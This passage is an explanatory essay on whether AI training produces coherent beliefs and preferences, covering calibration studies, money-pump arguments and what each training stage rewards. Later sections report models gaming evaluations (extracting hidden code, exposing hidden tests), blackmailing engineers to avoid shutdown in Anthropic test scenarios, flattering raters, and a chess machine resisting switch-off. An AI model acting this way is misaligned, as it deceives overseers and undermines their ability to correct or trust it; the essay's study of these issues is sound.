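A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the last step of the calculation makes these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.4 as the first token of a reply, and "will" a probability of 0.5 after "It", then the probability that the reply begins "It will" is 0.2. These probabilities obey the probability axioms whatever the model's parameters are, so an untrained model that produces gibberish is as coherent about strings of text as a trained one.

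A model's probabilities can be coherent as predictions of text but incoherent as credences about the weather. For example, a model could give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after "Will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.2 after "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" These are consistent as predictions of text because they are probabilities of the same word in two different contexts. But if we read them as credences about tomorrow's weather, they are the same incoherent credences that the forecaster had in the first section.

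Both figures could be accurate predictions of text. A question that begins "Is it true that …?" might appear mostly in articles that debunk rumours, where the next word is usually "No". The same claim might also appear in a quiz, where the answer is usually "Yes". A model that has learned these patterns will have a lower loss than one that gives the same answer in both places.

Training rewards consistency within a single text. Few writers say that it will certainly rain and then, a sentence later, that it will certainly stay dry. Once a text contains one of these statements, the model lowers its loss by assigning the other a lower probability. But this doesn't require its answers in separate conversations to agree.

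Training a model only to predict text can make it well calibrated about the meaning of its answers, even though the loss doesn't group together strings that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Models trained only to predict text, even the small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly.

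Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the argument about relabelling. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every string in its largest group. To do this, it must be able to predict how its answers are likely to be distributed before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains, but they only partly prove the other steps, which concern what training is likely to achieve.

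The researchers tested the idea by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. When the models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they often could not predict their final answers beforehand, and their calibration was poor. On these tasks, models trained only to predict text were underconfident. On school-level problems, for example, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave other answers. Models trained further with other rewards were also often poorly calibrated, and were usually overconfident.

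These measurements compare a model's answers to each question with the truth, not with its answers to other questions. If we ask a model which of a hundred runners will win, the probabilities of its different answers can't add up to more than 1, but if we ask a separate yes-or-no question about each runner, the probabilities of "Yes" could add up to 2, like the punter's credences. We would have to measure how often real models do this.

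### Can the pursuit of accuracy reduce coherence?

Thorstad's car buyer made better choices with a rule that produced a cycle. He argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that the same trade-off affects judgements of fact. For example, someone might want to know which of two cities is larger and have five clues, such as whether a city has an airport, ranked from most to least reliable.

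| | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clue 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Clue 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clue 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clue 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest method is to go down the list and stop at the first clue on which the cities differ. It ranks C above B and B above A by size, which is consistent but relies heavily on one clue. A more careful method stops only when one city is two clues ahead. It ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

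Thorstad identifies two general causes of this trade-off. One is that a thinker with more information has to be selective about when to use it. The careful method looks at all five clues to compare A with B, but only two to compare C with A. The other is the use of several methods, as the first section explained. Suppose you buy cereal each week for your aunt. You think hard about which brand she would prefer, then rely on memory until you decide to think again. By then the brand you chose has become smaller and more expensive, and you conclude that she would prefer the other. This contradicts your judgement of the week before, even though nothing relevant has changed in that week. If you had applied a simpler rule every week, you might never have changed your answer, and you would now be consistent but wrong.

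The cities example shows that this is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the careful method gives a credence of 1 to each of three propositions: that A is larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. One of these is false, so its Brier penalty is 1. The simple method is coherent but gets all three comparisons wrong, so its penalty is 3. Credences of 2/3 in each proposition are also coherent, and their penalty is 0.67. Their penalty would be lower than the careful method's whatever the true order was.

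A better coherent answer therefore exists, but neither method finds it. To find it, a thinker has to consider the three judgements together, which becomes harder as the number of judgements grows. A thousand cities make 499,500 pairs. A set of *n* propositions can be true or false in up to 2*ⁿ* combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 propositions.

De Bona and Staffel's results, mentioned in the first section, suggest that approximate coherence can still be worthwhile. With suitable measures, a thinker who moves any part of the way straight towards the nearest coherent set of probabilities becomes more accurate whatever happens. If the rain forecaster goes halfway, to 0.875 and 0.175, her Brier penalty falls by 0.00375, three quarters of the possible gain, and the bookmaker's profit falls from ten cents to five. Staffel later argued in *Unsettled Thoughts* that this double benefit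 explains why it is good to be less incoherent. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks her argument needs a small amendment.

However, the direction of the change matters. The forecaster who lowers 0.2 to 0.1 becomes fully coherent, but her penalty rises if it stays dry.

Thorstad accepts these results but replies that they concern finished sets of credences, whereas the trade-off concerns the methods that produce them. A thinker can't simply replace her credences with the nearest coherent ones. She has to change how she thinks, which may make her less accurate about other things. This argument is persuasive, but it relies on examples and on what seems plausible. Thorstad doesn't measure how much more accurate the careful method is across real cities, and he says that the trade-off occurs often, not always.

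Gradient descent also changes a method of answering questions, because each step adjusts parameters that the model uses for many of them. Suppose one adjustment would change the inconsistent answers 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.85 and 0.15. This would lower the penalty by 0.005 each time that pair of questions appears in the training data, but add 0.02 to the penalty on another question that appears equally often. Training would then favour keeping the inconsistency. A larger model might have enough capacity to correct the pair without changing its other answer.

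## Does rewarding task success produce coherent preferences?

As the first section explained, an agent that always took the highest-scoring option would choose consistently. Reward therefore pushes trained agents towards coherent preferences, but only in the choices they face during training. Some AI researchers have gone further and argued that any sufficiently capable agent will end up with coherent preferences, whatever its goals.

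### From sure losses to coherent agents

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving AI systems will tend to clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. Such a system then maximises expected utility, meaning that it chooses the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. For example, it would prefer a guaranteed utility of 6 to an even chance of 10 or 0, which has an average of 5.

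Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in the Arbital article that the first section introduced. It has three steps:

1. If an agent's preferences don't fit any utility function, it will in some situations do things that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes such behaviour when a better alternative is easy to find.
3. So a highly optimised agent will look to us as if it maximises expected utility.

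Here, "worse off" means that the agent loses resources and gets nothing it values in return, as Omohundro explains in the transcript of his talk, *AGI 08 talk: The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009). One example is the academic who paid the dean $60 to end up with his original offer. Yudkowsky gives an example without a cycle, based on a pattern of choice known as the Allais paradox.

| | First choice | Second choice |
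|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $1 million |
| Option B | 90% chance of $5 million | 9% chance of $5 million |

Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that the utility of $1 million is more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million. The second implies that 0.1 times the utility of $1 million is less than 0.09 times the utility of $5 million, and multiplying both sides by ten contradicts the first. The second choice is equivalent to a 10% chance of playing the first, so an agent that maximises expected utility would go for the same prize in both.

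This can lose a gambler money. Suppose he faces the second choice, and a switch determines which option he gets. It is set to A, and he pays a cent to move it to B. Someone then rolls a ten-sided die. Unless it shows a 9, he gets nothing on either setting. If it shows a 9, he now faces the first choice, so he pays another cent to move the switch back to A. Either way, he gets what he would have got by leaving the switch alone, minus one or two cents.

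Yudkowsky accepts, however, that no real agent has the resources to be perfectly coherent. For example, an agent may give a low probability when asked about a mathematical claim, then a higher one when asked whether the claim and a helpful lemma are both true, because it sees from the lemma how a proof could go. This violates the probability axioms, and to avoid all such cases the agent would have to think of every useful lemma in advance.

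Yudkowsky therefore limits his conclusion to inconsistencies that people can predict. If we can predict that an agent will make a large, harmful mistake, a more capable agent could predict it too and correct it. This seems right for an agent that looks for its own mistakes. But, as Yudkowsky allows, an agent that doesn't look may keep an inconsistency it could have found, particularly if its training never penalised that inconsistency.

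### What would remove the inconsistencies?

An argument can't change an agent by itself. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways in which the losses might:

- The agent notices them and reforms its own preferences.
- The people or the selection process that produce the agent make it more coherent.
- Coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones.

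Self-reform is the most demanding of these. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for it. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it involves many preferences at once. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth the agent's attention. The agent must see the loss as a reason to become coherent, rather than conclude that losing the money must be good because each trade was good. It must also be able to change its preferences. A gambler who loses two cents in an unusual game may fail the second condition even if he meets the others.

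Omohundro expected AI systems to be more coherent than animals because he expected them to improve themselves. In a talk in November 2007, he said that evolution "only fixes the bugs that are currently being exploited", so people are fairly rational in situations their ancestors often met but can be very irrational in new ones. He thought a self-improving system would also prepare for situations it had not yet met. Reward-based training is more like evolution, since it corrects behaviour that has already received too little reward. Omohundro's contrast therefore gives little reason to expect an agent that can't modify itself to be more coherent than an animal outside the situations in its training. Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for a system that people make powerful by running known algorithms on a lot of hardware, while preventing it from changing itself or building other agents.

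An agent that could make its preferences consistent might also decide not to. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out that an agent that maximises a utility function will sacrifice anything the function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. An agent that doesn't understand its own values very well could permanently lose some of them by writing such a function. Suppose someone cares about her health, her friends and her work, but writes down a formula that omits her friends. Following it would make her perfectly consistent, but she would lose far more than she would through a few bad trades. Becoming consistent is safe only if she gets the formula right, and a more capable agent might be better at this.

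Armstrong and colleagues also note that an agent that someone could exploit in theory may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they rarely let anyone take their money repeatedly with the same trick. The pressure to be consistent is strongest in competitive settings, where somebody is likely to look for weaknesses. Even there, its effect depends on how else the competitors differ. A trading program that loses 1% of its capital each month through inconsistent trades will have about 79% as much as an otherwise identical rival after two years. But if it also forecasts prices well enough to earn an extra 2% a month, it will overtake the rival.

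Grace thinks the pressure towards coherence is real but doesn't know how strong it is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure on us has apparently not been very strong. Grace considers this weak evidence about AI, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took evolution and human culture a very long time.

### Behaviour that fits any preference

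Grace sets out, and then replies to, Rohin Shah's objection that every possible sequence of actions maximises some utility function. Even a creature that twitches at random perfectly maximises a function that gives a value of 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else. So we can't predict anything about what an agent will do if we know only that it maximises expected utility. The academic who went round in a circle might have enjoyed the trip, like a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

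Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She also argues that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because it may be acting on different preferences. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is worse than the $5 one. An observer could say that the program wanted this outcome, but if it is driven by separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to change, if it can notice the problem and is able to.

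It will probably change in a fairly predictable way, too. Grace describes a creature that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to develop a taste for some exact sequence of purchases. She admits that it is often unclear what in an agent, apart from its behaviour, counts as a preference. She illustrates this with two couples in parked cars. One couple are happy sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple have something to resolve, so we would expect their car to move eventually.

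This is plausible for people and couples, whom we can ask for their reasons. For an AI system, somebody would have to identify its internal preferences before we could use the reply to predict anything. The objection is easier to answer for trained agents, because we usually know what the training rewarded. If the reward is the money left at the end of the day, and an agent pays for taxis that take it back to where it started, each such trip lowers its reward, so training makes the trips rarer. The agent might start out preferring circular trips, but it would be unlikely to keep that preference. However, this prediction comes from the reward and not from coherence alone, so Shah's logical point still holds.

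Knowing the reward also helps with the more practical problem of telling whether a real-world agent is coherent at all. Suppose a security robot goes from the front door to the back door, to the garage, and back to the front door, using up its battery. Its preferences form a cycle if we describe outcomes only by its location, but it is doing its job if we describe them by which doors it has checked in the past hour. The second description includes some of the robot's history, and if descriptions can include any amount of history, every possible route fits some ranking of outcomes.

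Uncertainty makes this worse, because if the robot skips the garage, it may not care about the garage or it may believe the garage is already locked. We can nearly always find some combination of beliefs and desires that explains a limited record of its behaviour. As with the animals choosing between foods, transitivity rules out some patterns of behaviour only if we first define the relevant outcomes. A reward for each door checked within the hour defines them for the robot, but many of the goals we would give a general assistant have no such definition.

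### Agents that don't rank everything

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind Omohundro's argument, which gives four conditions that preferences must meet to fit a utility function. Preferences must be transitive, they must satisfy the independence axiom (which the Allais choices violate), and they must be continuous, a technical condition on how they respond to small changes in probability. They must also be complete, which means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

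This theorem does not involve losses. To conclude that an agent must maximise expected utility or be exploitable, we need a separate argument that violating each condition leads to losses. That argument is hardest to make for completeness. Omohundro defended completeness in his 2007 talk by arguing that a system might have to choose between any two outcomes.

But an agent can pick an option without preferring it or being indifferent. Suppose a woman is offered a teaching job in her home town and a research job abroad, and can't say which is better. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for teaching would make her prefer the teaching job. It probably wouldn't, since the jobs differ in too many ways, so she has a gap in her preferences.

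This gap could cost her money. Suppose she has accepted the teaching job with the extra $100 a year. She could swap it for the research job, which she doesn't consider worse, and then swap that for the teaching job without the extra $100, which she doesn't consider worse than the research job. She would then earn $100 a year less than if she had made no swaps. Her preferences allow both swaps but don't require either.

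She can therefore protect herself by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid teaching job, she would refuse the worse-paid one and keep the research job. This rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive, she knows in advance what offers are coming, and she can work out what she would do at each stage. She does have to remember what she has turned down. A stricter rule, to swap only for something she definitely prefers, requires no memory but can make her miss a gain. If she began with the worse-paid teaching job and could reach the better-paid one only by first swapping to the research job, she would never make that first swap.

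The rule makes her act as if research were at least as good as the better-paid teaching job, but only within this series of offers, so it does not give her complete preferences. In another year, offered only research and the worse-paid teaching job, she might choose teaching, and the year after that she might choose the better-paid teaching job over research. No single ranking fits all three choices. Treating her as indifferent whenever she could have chosen either option does not help, because research would then have to be exactly as good as both teaching jobs, even though one is plainly better than the other.

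The gambler can also avoid his sure loss without changing his tastes, by deciding at the start to move the switch to B and leave it there. He pays one cent and gets the gamble he preferred, and his choices still don't fit any utility function. But when the die shows a 9, he has to give up a certain million that he now wants more. If he can't trust himself to do that, he may do better not to touch the switch.

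These examples weaken the first step of the argument. Sure losses put pressure on an agent to change something, but the agent may change how it plans and keep preferences that no utility function can represent.

### What reward settles

Reward-based training doesn't need the threat of a money pump. It usually scores an agent by its average total reward, so the best policy by that measure maximises an expected value by definition. Later rewards often count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the average total that the agent gets if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as well as possible. If *r* is the immediate reward and *s*′ the next situation, then

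*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + γ × the highest *Q* available in *s*′].

The best policy takes the action with the highest *Q* in every situation. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps is worth 8.1 now, so the agent should wait for it rather than take an immediate 8.

Real agents only approach this policy, and they approach it slowly where little is at stake. Suppose an agent chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise, and a single parameter sets the odds. With the simple learning rule from the first section, the average change in that parameter after each choice is

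step size × *p*(1 − *p*) × (reward for A − reward for B).

If *p* is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the parameter moves by 0.025 on average when A earns 1 more than B, but only by 0.00025 when A earns 0.01 more. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, training corrects any of these choices that earns less than its alternative, at the same speed as it would without the other two choices.

Training can also leave a cycle in place if one of the choices never comes up. Say a delivery robot earns a reward of 3 for taking parcel A, 2 for B and 1 for C. In training it often chooses between A and B and between B and C, but never between A and C. If the robot has a separate parameter for each pair, it will learn to take A over B and B over C, but the parameter for A and C will stay at its starting value. That value may well make the robot take C over A, and it has received no reward that would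 change this.

If the robot instead gives each parcel a single score and takes the one with the higher score, learning to choose A over B and B over C also settles the choice between A and C, because A must score above B and B above C. With a hundred parcels, the robot could learn the whole order from the 99 choices between parcels next to each other in that order, whereas with separate parameters for each pair it would need to practise all 4,950 pairs. Neural networks share parameters between situations, so they should carry over some of what they learn, but they don't necessarily have a single score for each outcome. How coherent an agent is in new choices therefore depends on how it represents the options, which the reward affects only indirectly.

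### Acting on beliefs that training supplied

Training on many varied tasks can make an agent act as if it also had coherent beliefs. Suppose half of the slot machines in a casino pay out $1 on 80% of plays, and the rest pay out $1 on 20%. They all look alike, each play costs $0.50, and the agent can play each machine at most twice. Playing every machine twice earns nothing on average. The best policy is to play once and play again only after a win, which earns an average of $0.09 per machine.

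A person using Bayes' rule would do the same. She would start with a credence of 0.5 that the machine is loose, raise it to 0.8 after a win, and expect to gain $0.18 from a second play. After a loss she would lower it to 0.2 and stop. Reward therefore favours behaviour that fits Bayes' rule, much as selection does in Lo and Zhang's model. But the agent only has to remember whether it won, so its success doesn't show that it calculates probabilities.

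The beliefs that fit the agent's behaviour describe the machines it was trained on. If it moves to a casino where only 10% of machines are loose, it should not play at all. A win there would raise the chance that a machine is loose to only about 31%. If the agent keeps its old policy, it will lose an average of about $0.27 per machine, while still acting exactly like someone with coherent beliefs who thinks half the machines are loose.

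### Rewarding an agent for having no preference

Designers could also use reward to discourage an agent from ranking certain outcomes. Omohundro imagined a chess machine whose only goal is to win as many games as possible, and which therefore resists being switched off. To avoid this, a designer might try to train an agent with no preference about how long it runs.

A simple reward scheme can favor an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs. In each session, the agent does two jobs and chooses a run length before each one. A perfectly done job earns 1 point, except that the second earns only half a point if its run is the same length as the first. The agent can't remember the first job when it starts the second. If it does both jobs perfectly, it earns 1.5 points per session by always choosing a long run, and an average of 1.75 by choosing each length with equal probability.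 It still earns the most by doing each job as well as it can.

If long runs earn 10% more than short ones, an agent that was merely indifferent before would switch to long runs entirely, but the best policy under this reward only raises the probability of a long run from 50% to about 57%. In this respect, an agent following that policy resembles the woman for whom an extra $100 didn't settle the choice of job.

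The agent's policy is still the best one for maximizing total reward per session, which is a perfectly consistent goal. The consistent ranking applies to whole sessions rather than single choices, just as it applied to the nesting animals' whole lineage, which grew fastest when its members split between two sites. After training, however, repeating a choice may no longer halve its reward, and the agent may keep choosing at random only if that habit carries over.

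## What does each stage of AI training reward?

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, and each stage rewards something different. The model first learns to predict text. Developers then reward it for responses that people like, for results that a program can check, and for conduct that fits a written description. These later stages often overlap.

| Stage | What earns a good score | Consistency it could favour |
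|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Giving a high probability to the words people wrote | Agreement within one text |
| Preference tuning | Responses that raters prefer | A single ranking of the possible responses to one request |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | A final result that passes a check | Transitive choices between ways of doing a practised task |
| Character training | Responses that fit a document about how the model should behave | Similar conduct in different conversations |

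### Predicting what people write

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that 70% of the writers who discuss a popular myth repeat it and 30% correct it. If a model can't predict from the context which kind of writer produced a passage, it gets the lowest loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.7. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large collections of text contain many factual errors and that models have reproduced them.

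They also argue that pre-training would lead to false statements even if the text contained no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. But a sentence that begins "Her birthday is" nearly always ends with a date, so a model needs to give most of its probability to dates, nearly all of them wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, but it would predict text badly. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), adds that the later stages of training reduce such errors but make models less well calibrated.

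A model can make these errors and still have coherent probabilities. If it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, its probabilities add up to 1, but it still outputs a single date each time it answers. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. These answers contradict one another as statements of belief, but they could all be samples from the same wide spread of probabilities.

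### Winning approval

In preference tuning, people compare responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each response a score, and the bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring response. Developers then use these scores as rewards.

This method can produce a consistent ranking even when the raters' majority preferences are inconsistent. As with the worms and odours, a majority can prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A even if each rater's own ranking is consistent. No three numbers can reproduce this cycle, and if the three majorities are the same size, the best fit gives all three responses the same number. Training on the resulting reward pushes the model towards a single ranking of the responses to that request.

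Training on human ratings doesn't push the model to give different people compatible answers, because a rater who sees only one conversation can't penalise the model for contradicting it in another. If raters like being told they are right, the model gets the highest ratings by praising a film to someone who loved it and criticising it to someone who hated it.

Approval also differs from accuracy, because a rater can reward only what looks right. The two often coincide, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference tuning makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But they show that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

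### Why a right-or-wrong grade rewards guessing

For some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known one or by running code through a set of tests. The usual reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. An answer that is 30% likely to be right therefore earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues show that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

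Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know" while the other guesses and is right 30% of the time. With one point per correct answer, the model that guesses scores 72 and the other scores 60. If each wrong answer also lost a point, the 28 wrong guesses would lower the first score to 44, below the other model's 60.

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, the published tests developers use to compare their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, so a developer who wants a high ranking has little reason to teach a model to decline to answer. A right-or-wrong reward in training discourages declining more directly.

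They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point if *t* is 0.5 and 9 points if *t* is 0.9. Answering then scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" exactly when the chance of being right is above *t*. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points with the lower threshold, but 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 with the higher one.

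A model that guesses when its answers are graded only as right or wrong can still be coherent. It could have a credence of 0.3 in an answer and give it anyway, because that is the best way to get marks. This harms users, who can't tell the model's guesses from its high-credence answers.

### Rewarding honest confidence

One remedy is to have the model give a confidence with each answer and to score both. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If the model gives confidence *q*, its reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

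Here are the average rewards when the model's best answer is 30% likely to be right.

| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer, with a confidence of 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Best answer, with a confidence of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| An answer certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model still gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The new reward discourages presenting a guess as knowledge, though not guessing itself.

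The logarithmic rule is also proper, but it would not work here. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while an answer the model knew to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would earn 0. The model would therefore do better to give the wrong answer whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. The Brier rule avoids this problem because its penalty is at most 1.

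Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had only been pre-trained. They used 20,000 questions that a reader could answer by combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

| Training | Correct answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
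|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In a similar experiment with maths problems, the Brier penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy barely changed. Telling the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to think about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the paragraph questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

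The pre-trained model's poor calibration is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that such models are usually well calibrated, because the two studies measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often a model's sampled answers agreed, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to write its confidence as a number. The agreement among a model's answers can reflect its chance of being right even if the number it writes does not.

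After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the share of correct answers and the calibration error add up to 1, as they would for a model that always claimed to be 100% confident. The model gave no confidence figures during that training, so the reward neither favoured nor corrected such claims.

Damani and colleagues also tested for coherence. They asked each question several times and added up the model's average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not have been above 1. The model trained with the Brier penalty had totals close to 1 on the kind of question it had practised. On some other kinds, its totals were above 1 but lower than those of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

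The reward did not depend on these totals. But this training method scores several attempts at each question, so it can penalise the model's confidence in rival answers. The dominance theorem gives some reason to expect more coherence when that happens. On unfamiliar questions, the model has only the habits that carry over from training. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that it may still be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

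### When passing the check isn't doing the task

A program that checks a model's results can't always detect how the model got them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code designed to expose the hidden tests.

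| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It also says the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

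This test used a finished model, so it doesn't show what caused the cheating, but a reward for passing checks could encourage it. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 40% of the time, while exploiting a flaw in the check succeeds 90% of the time. If each success earns a reward of 1, but developers catch a fraction *d* of the exploits and give them no reward, cheating earns 0.9(1 − *d*) on average. This is more than the 0.4 earned by honest attempts unless developers catch at least about 56% of the exploits.

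Even then, the reward penalises only detected cheating. METR says it could become more worried if it saw much less bad behaviour in future models, because they might have learned to evade detection.

A model can do all this and still be coherent. If it always takes the route most likely to pass the check, its choices fit a single ranking, though not the one its developers wanted. Rewarding results can make a model more consistent in pursuing the score but no more consistent in doing what its users ask.

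### Training on a written character

Some developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its Claude models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them, and to try to predict their own behaviour accurately. It also wants Claude to have a stable identity, partly because it expects this to make Claude's behaviour more predictable. This standard explicitly includes consistency, unlike the scores in the other stages.

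Such a document affects a model only if it is turned into training data or a score. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude criticises and revises its own responses during training, using the document's principles. Claude also writes example conversations and ranks possible responses, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. These rankings can be used like raters' choices in preference tuning, but they are based on a shared document instead of each rater's taste.

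Judging responses against a shared standard can make behaviour more consistent even if nobody compares the responses with each other, just as perfectly accurate beliefs are coherent. A model that perfectly followed a document free of contradictions would behave consistently wherever the document settled what to do. But Anthropic says its document is probably unclear or even contradictory in places.

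Models don't follow such documents perfectly, either. OpenAI measured how often its models comply with its Model Spec and found rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec changed after it trained the older models, which accounts for some of the difference. A model that complied 87% of the time, independently in each conversation, would comply in both of two conversations only 76% of the time.

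The Model Spec also doesn't require a single ranking of outcomes. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model that does this could write one user a speech supporting a new tax and another user a speech opposing it. It would be following the same rule both times, so this is no more inconsistent than an animal preferring food when hungry and water when thirsty.

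How far this training carries over to new situations depends on what it contains. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's alignment training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and didn't carry over well to settings where the model could take actions. Training a model on examples of good conduct in similar scenarios reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding reasoning about values to the same examples reduced it to 3%.

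Anthropic then tried examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These worked just as well with 1/28 of the data, though they were less like the test. This suggests that teaching reasons carries over to new situations better than teaching actions. But the test measures bad behaviour, not inconsistency, and a model that always blackmailed people would be consistent. To reward coherence directly, developers would have to compare a model's responses to related questions, and Anthropic does not describe doing this.

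### Natural selection or breeding?

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and natural selection acts on whole animals, so a slightly harmful gene can spread because it accompanies a useful one. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's effect on the loss, so it can correct many small faults at once if they affect the loss. Developers also choose the loss and can change it when they don't like the results.

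Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development is nevertheless a form of natural selection because it meets the three standard conditions of variation, differing success and inheritance. Since natural selection usually produces selfish animals, he expects competition between companies and between countries to favour AI systems that are similarly selfish, deceptive and eager for power.

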